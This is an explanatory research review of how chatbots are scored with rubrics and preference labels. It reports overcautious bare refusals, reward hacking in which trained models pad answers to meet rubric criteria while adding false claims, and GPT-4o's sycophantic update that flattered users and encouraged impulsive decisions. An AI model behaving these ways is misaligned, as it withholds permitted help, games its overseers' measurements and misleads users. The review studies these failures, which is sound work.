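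Asking workers to pick the more harmful reply also meant that the labels recorded what a chatbot should avoid, but not what an excellent reply to a dangerous request would look like. A bare refusal was enough to score well and was easy to learn. Some early chatbots were so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted a chatbot more like a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why a request was harmful and try to talk the user out of it. They planned to have workers choose the best reply instead, although some workers in early trials had found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one.

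Researchers still use these labels. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness set, the harmlessness set or both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one set. Nearly half of the neurons that the researchers linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both. Copying these shared neurons' activity into a model trained on both sets pushed its scores one way when the activity came from a helpfulness model and the opposite way when it came from a harmlessness model.

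This is good evidence that the two sets of labels compete inside small models, but it doesn't show that the values themselves conflict. On an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, the harmlessness models picked the better answer 18% of the time, compared with 87% for the helpfulness models. On one test designed to make the worse answer look good, the harmlessness models picked the better answer 74% of the time and the helpfulness models 23%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes models more robust to misleading answers. A simpler explanation is that the harmlessness models had learned to prefer the less accommodating answer, which is the better one when the more accommodating answer is misleading.

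A cleaner dataset would label the same answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) points out that PKU-SafeRLHF does this. In that study, which trained models on one quality after another, harmlessness stayed stable with PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas training on Anthropic's sets caused partial losses. PKU-SafeRLHF also has a much stronger harmlessness signal, so the shared answers may not explain the difference.

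### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

A chatbot that can only comply or refuse must choose between helpfulness and harmlessness on every doubtful request. OpenAI largely trained its earlier models this way, to comply or refuse depending on the request's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

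Their alternative, safe-completion training, scores the answer itself. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

where *s* is the answer's safety and *h* its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. An answer can earn helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. A bare refusal therefore earns little even though it is safe, and a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing. Between these extremes, some compensation remains: an answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.6 gets 0.54, while a fully safe one with *h* = 0.5 gets 0.50.

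Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed in many other ways. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
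| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In a larger test on about 9,000 prompts, a model judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 4. In the controlled pair, safe completions raised the score by more than a point on malicious prompts and slightly on other prompts. Part of the large gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2, even if the user is no closer to what they asked for. The human reviewers compared answers directly, without that scale, so their preferences are stronger evidence that the answers improved.

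Selection also affects the judge's helpfulness scores, because Yuan and colleagues averaged them only over safe answers. Suppose a model gives 60 full answers that score 4, 20 refusals that score 1 and 20 unsafe answers. Its average over the safe answers is 3.25. If a new version replaces the unsafe answers with safe, partial ones that score 3, the average falls to 3.20, although the other answers are unchanged. Selection can push the average up or down, depending on which answers become safe, so the average should be read together with the share of safe answers.

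The remaining conflict concerns details that would help a legitimate user and a dangerous one equally. For the fireworks request, GPT-5 withheld the figures but offered a list of specifications to request from the manufacturer and a template for the calculation without the numbers. A licensed technician might find these useful but would still lack the figures. If the model can't tell who is asking, no answer can give the technician the numbers and keep them from everyone else. The same applies to biology, where safe completions offer general information but withhold operational steps. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair matched the other model on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

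Examples in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) suggest that the remaining conflict depends heavily on the request. With a harmlessness weight of 0.5, the model responded to a request for a sexually explicit scene by offering to write a romantic one instead. At 0.8, it simply refused. For a question about a personal relationship, the same increase mainly changed the tone and left the core advice the same.

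### When training finds only the trade-off

A training method can produce a trade-off between helpfulness and safety even if some answers do well on both. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied AI agents that carry out tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't state the new dose. An agent that guessed the dose and changed the order got 3 out of 3 for helpfulness but 1 for safety. One that asked for the dose got 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Agents that use their tools to find a safe approach before acting typically get 3 on both.

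Across 3,888 attempts by 27 models, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated, with an *R*² of 0.01. *R*² is the share of the variation in one score that a straight line can predict from the other. Plaut then trained four models on safety, helpfulness or both, in different orders. Across the trained models, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness, with an *R*² of 0.77. Training on the average of the two scores gave a result that fit the same trade-off.

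The agents' options therefore didn't force the trade-off that appeared in training. Plaut doesn't know whether the trade-off came from the training method, a shortage of data or some deeper interaction between safety and helpfulness. The combined goal had far fewer usable training examples than either goal alone, so its poor result is hard to interpret.

### Completeness and concision

Training rubrics mostly list things to include. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90.2% of the criteria in RubricHub, a widely used collection, require something to be present and 8.6% require something to be absent. In a weighted sum, points for added material can offset points lost to padding, so training favors longer answers.

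Giving more weight to things to avoid is an obvious remedy, but it barely helped. Ryu and colleagues instead changed the formula. Their method, FORK, combines the usual weighted coverage of the rubric, *R*, with a measure of precision, *P*:

1. A model judge splits the answer into units of about one sentence and finds the criteria that each sentence helps to meet.
2. Each criterion has one point of credit, shared equally among those sentences. If three sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a third of a point.
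3. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer.
4. The judge separately checks whether each sentence is factually correct. *P* is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

The reward is a weighted harmonic mean:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

A *β* above 1 gives coverage more influence. With *β* = 1, an answer with coverage of 0.3 and precision of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.375. If cutting material lowers coverage to 0.2 and raises precision to 0.65, the reward falls to 0.31, though a simple average would rise from 0.40 to 0.425. The harmonic mean thus makes it harder to raise the reward by improving one measure at the expense of the other.

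Ryu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on medical rubrics, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the results:

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Average length (characters) | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, more weight on things to avoid | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
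| Coverage, plus criteria for necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, *β* = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The abstract's starting figure of 10.6% for the last column comes from another method, which adds criteria during training. On HealthBench, the judge preferred the coverage-trained model to the untrained one in 7.1% of comparisons, and the FORK-trained model to the untrained one in 74.1%. Science answers had been padded less, and the preference rate for them rose from 38.6% to 61.5% with *β* = 1.25.

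With *β* = 1.25, the medical model matched the 35.8% coverage of ordinary training in less than half the length. Most of the apparent conflict between completeness and concision therefore came from the reward. Some remained, since lowering *β* from 1.25 to 1 raised precision by 4.2 points but lowered coverage by 3.3. That could be a real conflict or a limit of a small model.

FORK's precision also depends on the rubric. A useful sentence that meets no listed criterion counts as unnecessary. If three sentences repeat one essential idea, a threshold of half a point could mark all three as unnecessary, even though the reader needs one of them.

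### The case for keeping conflicts visible

Scoring dimensions separately can reveal value conflicts that one overall score hides. An overall preference for GPT-5's answer about fireworks wouldn't show that the technician got less detail. With separate scores, a developer could see this and decide whether, for example, verified professionals should get more.

Vu and colleagues' experiment supports keeping conflicts in the data. They trained three models on each of three datasets, then repeated the training after removing every pair of answers on which two dimensions disagreed about which answer was better. This lowered the average reward in all nine cases, but only slightly except on PKU-SafeRLHF. The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice the difference.

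Dimensions also often disagree when the values behind them are not opposed. Two unrelated dimensions would favor different answers in half of all pairs, and at least two of five unrelated dimensions would disagree in about 94%. Among the pairs that the training method selected, 50% to 60% had conflicts between PKU-SafeRLHF's two dimensions, and 58% to 80% had conflicts among HelpSteer's five. Only the PKU-SafeRLHF rates exceed what unrelated scores could produce, and only slightly. The method also tends to select conflicting pairs, which would raise the rates in both datasets.

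Vu and colleagues accept that some conflicts are uninformative. In one pair, both answers refused to give a senator's address and ended with the same sentence, but one was rated slightly more helpful and the other slightly more harmless.

Their examples of genuine trade-offs are also questionable. When a user asked for help with a phishing website, a refusal that offered guidance on building a legitimate site scored 11.8 for helpfulness and 12.3 for harmlessness, while a bare refusal scored −5.1 and 18.5. Neither answer helps the user to phish, so the difference in harmlessness may reflect the reward model more than the risk.

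### Testing a conflict

The most direct test is to decide what score counts as doing well, then look for a response that reaches it on both dimensions. An expert could write one, or a researcher could sample answers from several models. Finding one such response rules out a real conflict for that prompt, but failing to find one is weaker evidence. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports that over 30% of a model's responses to safety prompts got the lowest helpfulness score, and that sampling 64 responses instead of 16 didn't improve the pattern. More samples from one model may only repeat the same kinds of answer. Plaut's data contained answers that were both safe and helpful partly because it included answers from stronger models, such as GPT-5.1.

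A researcher can also compare correlations within and between prompts. Suppose a chatbot's answers to medical questions average 3 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, while its refusals of hacking requests average 1 and 4. Across all the answers, the two scores will tend to be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated among answers to any one prompt. A real conflict should appear among different answers to the same prompt. Pooling prompts can also hide a conflict, so Plaut's *R*² of 0.01 across many tasks doesn't rule out trade-offs within some of them.

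Finally, a researcher can redefine one dimension and rescore the same responses. If the conflict disappears, the old definition caused it. OpenAI changed its training and its definition of helpfulness at the same time, so its results can't separate the two effects.

A new definition can also hide a real conflict. Plaut's benchmark originally had instructions for scoring helpfulness that essentially asked whether the agent had completed the task safely. Plaut removed every reference to safety so that the helpfulness and safety scores could differ. People who haven't seen either definition should check whether the responses that score well under the new one give users what they need.

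## What do rubrics leave out?

Rubrics leave out qualities that their writers forgot, could not foresee or could not put into words. Forgetting alone accounts for many of these omissions. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports that business students, when asked what mattered to them in a familiar decision, missed more than half of what they later recognized as relevant.

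The students first wrote down all their objectives, for choosing a business school in two of the studies and for choosing a summer internship in the third. They then read a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked those they had already written down. The averages were:

| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked | Already written down | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
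| Business school, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 (56%) |
| Business school, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 (54%) |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 (53%) |

The internship students were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, but that didn't help much. They rated the objectives they missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they listed. In the two studies of business schools, 71% and 79% of students missed at least one of their own top five objectives.

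Some students may have ticked items merely because they sounded sensible. Bond and colleagues added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it got only 2.9. This suggests the students took the ratings seriously, but it is weaker evidence about the ticking, because this objective wasn't on the list they ticked.

Asking more people helps reduce omissions. Keeney interviewed 12 executives of a new software company, Seagate Software, for about an hour each and combined their answers into 39 objectives, which the group agreed represented its aims. On average, each executive had named 14 of them, or 36%. No objective was named by more than nine executives, and ten objectives were named by only one or two. Based on these counts, three executives picked at random would have missed about 11 of the 39 on average, and six would have missed about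 4. The true number of missed objectives is probably higher in both cases, since the 39 don't include any that all twelve forgot.

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to help one person working alone. They had 295 business students list objectives for an internship (6.4 on average), then gave them a second chance with different instructions:

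| Instruction | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| The same request, after a warning that people usually miss over half | 2.77 |
| The warning, with a request for at least three more | 3.08 |
| The warning, with a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |
| The warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |

The students considered the added objectives about as important as the original ones. Politely asking people to check the list had almost no effect, probably because most thought they had finished.

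Examples didn't help either. In another study, students who saw four sample objectives didn't list significantly more than students who saw none, after an adjustment for the samples, and they later recognized more objectives that they had missed (10.8 compared with 7.9). A team that starts from somebody else's rubric may narrow its thinking in the same way. Language models may differ from people, since Dhole and Agichtein's model missed fewer of the physicians' criteria when given rubrics for similar questions.

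### Criteria that appear during grading

Even a careful rubric writer can miss a criterion because nothing has yet brought it to mind. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, considers university work with no single right answer, such as essays and designs, where two very different pieces can be equally good. A grader who judges a piece as a whole notices whatever stands out and then names criteria to explain the grade, while a grader with a preset list has to settle on the criteria before reading anything. Sadler argues that the two methods would give many pieces different grades even if graders made no mistakes, because separate scores for each criterion often miss a work's special characteristics.

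He argues for this but doesn't test it on grades. He also exempts tasks for which a fixed list covers everything that quality means. If students have to devise a method for solving a class of technical problems, for example, it may be enough to check whether the method works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases.

Some qualities are also hard to put into words. *Problems with grading rubrics for complex assignments*, a blog post about another of Sadler's papers, gives this as one of his reasons for opposing preset criteria for complex work. Even when everyone recognizes such a quality, more time or more colleagues won't necessarily help rubric writers describe it.

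In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed that people changed their criteria while grading AI output. Nine practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria and asked them to grade a language model's answers. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers and reinterpreted criteria they already had. The researchers named this criteria drift. People have to grade answers to discover the criteria they need for grading.

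A rubric that nobody revises after reading real answers will probably lack something its writer would have wanted. The experts who wrote RubricBench's criteria never saw the answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a favorite, but they also couldn't use the answers to discover what they had missed. A developer could instead draft a rubric from the prompts, grade a few dozen answers, revise the rubric, and then regrade those answers so that all the grades rest on the same criteria.

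### A better judge with the same rubric

A more accurate judge can't make up for what a rubric omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on medical and science rubrics at the data company Scale AI. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models then checked the results.

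The judge's mistakes were part of the problem. As training with GPT-4o-mini went on, the three stronger models unanimously rejected a growing share of the newly earned credit, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. One common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

The other problem remained when the judge was good. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the three stronger models compare its answers with the original model's. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, were:

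| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges worked without the prompt-specific rubrics, but their instructions named the five qualities, told them to pay special attention to factual correctness, and said that an answer with many items and several errors should score below a shorter, accurate one. The trained model had learned to write something close to that longer, less accurate kind of answer. The 78.4% therefore shows that two sets of criteria disagree, and judges given no criteria might have favored the original model by less. They would probably still have favored it, since the judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* saw no criteria and also preferred the untrained medical model.

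The fall in correctness needs a similar qualification, because the trained model could have scored lower without becoming less accurate per claim. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of the criteria for what to include also made more factual claims, and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. On the judges' scale, one or two errors earned a 5, and three or four earned a 3. If 5% of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and earns a 5, while an answer with 60 claims contains three and earns a 3. A patient who reads the whole of the longer answer still sees three false statements instead of one.

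These rubrics gave about nine tenths of their weight to things a response should include. Criteria for making some specific statement carried 49.4% of the weight, while criteria that required the judge to check whether an answer was true carried 3.6%. Giving a quality so little weight has almost the same effect on training as omitting it.

A rubric can include criteria for safety and still miss most of what makes an answer safe, a problem Messick calls construct underrepresentation. The trained model met 60% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 26%, but the judges working without the rubrics rated its answers slightly less safe than before. Even a dangerous answer can easily include advice to see a doctor.

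### What kinds of quality go missing

It is easy to overlook whether an answer did the task at all, because most answers do. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a method that learns criteria from preference data. The method builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, then selects six for each prompt. On RubricBench, a judge picked the better answer 82.8% of the time with these criteria and 83.1% with the experts' rubrics.

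One user pasted in a self-introduction for graduate school and asked for help polishing it. The first answer gave four bullet points of suggestions, and the second gave the full revised text. The learned criteria, which covered clear bullet structure and coherence, favored the first answer. The experts' rubric required a revised self-introduction, as the user had asked, instead of an analysis, so it favored the second.

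The experts' rubrics had gaps too. Another user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The better answer did this in one paragraph. The worse one added unrequested material about language practice sessions, but it ranked higher under the experts' rubric because of its completeness.

The two sets of criteria reached different verdicts on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, and each was right in about half of them. Both were wrong on 42 pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, that number would have been about 33, so knowing where one rubric fails says little about where the other will. Two rubrics with the same accuracy can therefore have quite different gaps, and an accuracy figure doesn't reveal them. (Some of these errors may be the judge's and have nothing to do with the criteria.)

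Fit to the person asking is harder to add to a rubric, because the rubric's writer usually doesn't know who that is. For *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 8,298 pairs of answers to questions from people with described backgrounds and habits. Human evaluators chose the answer in each pair that was more helpful and better suited to the person. The paper mentions a skier from Northeast China who asks what to eat to recover faster. Good advice would consider the cold climate and the local diet, which the question doesn't mention.

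Tao and colleagues had a reward model score the answers on HelpSteer2's five attributes and found that none of the scores correlated much with the evaluators' choices. They conclude that the five attributes don't cover personalization. But the chosen answer had the higher score on each attribute in about 70% of pairs, well above chance.

Both results can be true because the correlation pools answers to different questions. Suppose an attribute favors the chosen answer in 70% of pairs. If average scores were similar across questions, the attribute would correlate with being chosen at about 0.35. If the variance between questions were four times the random variance between answers to the same question, the correlation would fall to about 0.16, even though the attribute would still favor the chosen answer in 70% of pairs. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the attributes miss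 personalization.

Their more convincing result is that models chose the better-suited answer more often when they had the person's profile. A rater without the profile lacks information that affects which answer is better, and no wording of the criteria can supply it.

Variety doesn't belong to any single answer, so a rubric that scores answers one at a time can't measure it. A model's average score is

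$$\bar s=\sum_y p(y)\,s(y)$$

where *p(y)* is how often the model gives answer *y* and *s(y)* is that answer's score. The average is highest when the model always gives a top-scoring answer. If a thousand people ask for a bakery name, a model that suggests the same name to all of them scores as well as one that suggests a thousand equally good names. If that one name scores slightly above the rest, training on the score favors repeating it. Many training methods also penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which preserves some variety, but the rubric contributes nothing to it.

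In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) compared short stories by writers who could get story ideas from a language model with stories by writers who couldn't. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another, which a reader scoring one story at a time could not notice.

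Originality and voice are qualities of a single answer, and some rubrics include them. But designers often drop them, or raters can't agree on them. HelpSteer left out creativity and humor, for example, and raters of the Korean essays agreed poorly about creativity of content. Rubrics written for one prompt can also work against originality. If a model derives the criteria from sample answers, a good answer that takes an unexpected approach will meet few of them.

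A rubric can get the main point right and still omit voice. The expert criterion that settled the self-introduction case required a revised text, but not one that still sounded like the applicant, which an admissions officer might care about.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some effects of an answer appear only over many conversations. For example, on April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

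According to *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI ran safety tests and automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness before the release. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users of the old version. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

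Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The missing evaluation was only part of the cause. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users often like replies that agree with them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how a reply feels when the user reads it, so it can't capture later effects, such as the user quitting a job a month later because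 a chatbot had praised the idea.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early.

The first of these changes adds a criterion for a fault that OpenAI now knew about. The rule about blocking releases helps more with unknown faults, because a tester's unease can count before anyone has named the fault. But the users' ratings were also overall judgments, and they favored the sycophantic model, so the episode doesn't show that overall judgments generally catch what a list of measurements leaves out.

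### Writing a bad answer that gets full marks

A simple way to find omissions is to write an answer that meets every criterion and is still bad. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter telling the landlord that the heating has stopped working, and the rubric has four criteria: the letter reports the fault, asks for a repair, is polite and says how to reach the tenant. Each of these letters would get full marks:

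- One offers to pay for the repair, although the tenant never suggested it.
- One gives a phone number that the chatbot made up.
- One takes two pages to describe the history of the boiler.

The three letters show that the rubric needs criteria against making concessions on the user's behalf, inventing facts, and padding, respectively. Someone who hasn't seen the rubric should confirm that the letters are bad, because the rubric's writer may be too quick to accept anything that meets its criteria.

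A language model can write many such answers quickly. Roy and colleagues used one to attack criteria one at a time, but a designer can also give a model the whole rubric and ask it to meet every item. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics in the original model's instructions, its score rose from about 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. Reading a few dozen of these answers would give the designer an early idea of what the rubric rewards, though a model may learn other ways to score well during training.

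A bad answer that earns full marks proves that the rubric is missing something, but failing to write one is weak evidence that the rubric is complete, because a person who forgot a quality when writing the rubric may forget it again when looking for gaps. The remedies that worked for Bond and colleagues should also help here: asking several people separately, warning them that first attempts usually miss about half of the relevant qualities, and asking each person for a specific number of bad answers.

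The designer shouldn't add a criterion for every fault. Most chatbots will never offer to pay a tenant's repair bill, and a rubric with 50 prohibitions would be slow to apply and full of overlaps. One general criterion, such as doing what the user asked without adding facts or commitments, would cover the first two letters and many others like them, but it would be harder to judge consistently than a narrow one.

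### When a partial rubric is enough

A short rubric can leave out qualities on purpose. A team that wants to know whether its chatbot cites sources correctly does not need to score humor, and a teacher may grade only the skill that students practiced that week. These omissions are harmless as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of overall quality.

Even a rubric for overall quality can omit a lot and still work if the missing qualities tend to accompany the ones it measures. Careful writers usually get both the facts and the tone right, so a score for factual accuracy is also some evidence of good tone. Training a model to raise the score can weaken this correlation, because the model learns the easiest ways to raise it, which may not improve the qualities the rubric omits.

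When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled answers to all prompts from all stages of training, answers that met more criteria seemed to contain no more false claims than others, or even fewer, because hard questions produced both low scores and many errors. But when they followed each prompt through training, answers that met more criteria contained more false claims (a correlation of 0.18). A developer who checked the rubric only on the pooled answers would have missed this.

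Omissions can do harm even without training. Nobody had optimized the self-introduction answers against the learned criteria, and the judge still chose the suggestions over the finished text. The risk is highest when two answers differ mainly in a quality the rubric omits, and such pairs are common in RubricBench because its designers looked for difficult cases. Choosing between versions of a model is also a mild form of optimization. A company that tests ten versions and releases the one with the best scores is selecting for whatever raises those scores, including faults its evaluations don't measure.

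## Is one overall judgment better than a sum of parts?

Neither an overall judgment nor a sum of parts is better in general. Formulas that combine separate pieces of information usually predict outcomes at least as well as experts' overall judgments. But most AI answers have no outcome to predict, and when researchers grade written work, the better method depends on what they count as a good answer.

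### When there is an outcome to predict

The evidence for formulas goes back to a 1954 book in which Paul Meehl asked whether a psychologist or a formula makes better predictions from the same information about a person. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the two approaches. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the information over informally and sometimes discusses it with colleagues. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer.

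In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the clinician's overall judgment was more accurate in no more than 5% of 136 studies. So neither method had a clear advantage in about half of the studies or more.

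The formula's inputs can include people's judgments, such as an interviewer's ratings. The finding therefore supports Dawes's view that people should judge the separate features and let a formula combine them.

Meehl's comparison needs an outcome, such as how long a patient survived, to show which prediction was right. Yang and colleagues explain in *JudgmentBench* that legal writing has no such test, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts and a weak one can win when the law clearly favors its side. Without an outcome, researchers have to check each method against some other judgment, and their choice can decide which method wins. Using experts' overall ratings as the standard would favor overall judgment, while using an expert-written rubric would favor rubrics.

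Researchers can still measure whether raters agree with one another. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) once refused to switch to separate ratings for grant proposals because nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, made the comparison at scientific conventions. Some participants gave each talk one overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. Separate ratings produced higher agreement in four of six sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. Agreement on posters was also higher with separate ratings, but the difference was not significant.

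Some of this advantage probably comes from averaging. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of five such ratings of the same quality has a reliability of 0.83, provided their errors are independent. One rater's five scores share some errors, so the real gain is smaller. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the raters measured the right thing.

Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, had people evaluate colleges and job applicants both overall and part by part. In the two college experiments, totals of the separate ratings followed the stated facts about each college more closely than the overall ratings did. The totals also matched people's choices between pairs of colleges more closely when there were 10 colleges to rate, but not when there were 60.

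Participants nevertheless preferred giving overall ratings in all three experiments. The third experiment, on job applicants, tested whether this was because an overall rating makes it easier to let in appealing but illegitimate considerations. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant information. But a total calculated from four ratings is bound to follow those four things closely. If something else legitimately mattered, the total would leave it out and still look more consistent.

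### The case against listing reasons

Analyzing reasons can make an overall judgment worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students rate strawberry jams. Some first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam, and their ratings agreed less with experts' than the ratings of students who just rated the jams. In a second study, students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

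Wilson and Schooler suggested a different cause for each group. Analyzing reasons may draw attention to things that are easy to name but not very important. Rating many attributes may make all the options seem more alike, because each has some good points and some bad ones.

The students in these experiments made the final choice themselves, and nobody added up their ratings. The experiments are therefore more relevant to a rater who works through a list and then gives one overall score. They don't show that a sum of ratings is worse than an overall judgment.

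Comparative judgment avoids lists altogether. A rater reads two essays and picks the better one, many raters do this for many pairs, and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each essay a strength *θ*, and the probability that a rater prefers essay *i* to essay *j* is

$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

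If two essays are equally strong, each wins half the time. If one is stronger by 1, it wins 73% of the time.

The method rests on the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 observation that people can compare two things more reliably than they can assign a value to one. Yang and colleagues, who reviewed the research, report that comparison reduces the unreliability of rubric grades for complex work such as essays and takes less mental effort. It also suits the open-ended work for which Sadler opposed preset criteria. However, rubrics can also produce high agreement between raters.

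### Lawyers choosing and lawyers scoring

JudgmentBench tests two ways of grading professional work: comparing answers with each other and scoring them against rubrics. Its 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, and include drafting a client email about a merger and finding weaknesses in an opponent's motion. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with points for what an answer should include and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

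Yang and colleagues tried to set each answer's quality when generating it, so that neither rubric scores nor pairwise choices would define quality. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. They generated 50 answers per level for each task, then recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

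| | Choosing between answers | Scoring with the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs in which the intended better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlations make the gap look larger than it is for a single lawyer, because they combine all the judgments on a task. Each pair of levels received about 17 choices per task. If each choice is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores can't produce a similar gain if the rubric itself doesn't favor the better answers. A team that collects one judgment per pair can therefore expect an advantage of about 13 percentage points.

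The rubrics did badly mainly because their criteria rarely distinguished the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on individual positive criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. An excellent answer earned more points than an intermediate one in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. These rubrics may be good at checking whether a memo covers the right provisions but poor at detecting the differences that the prompts created, and another rubric could detect them better.

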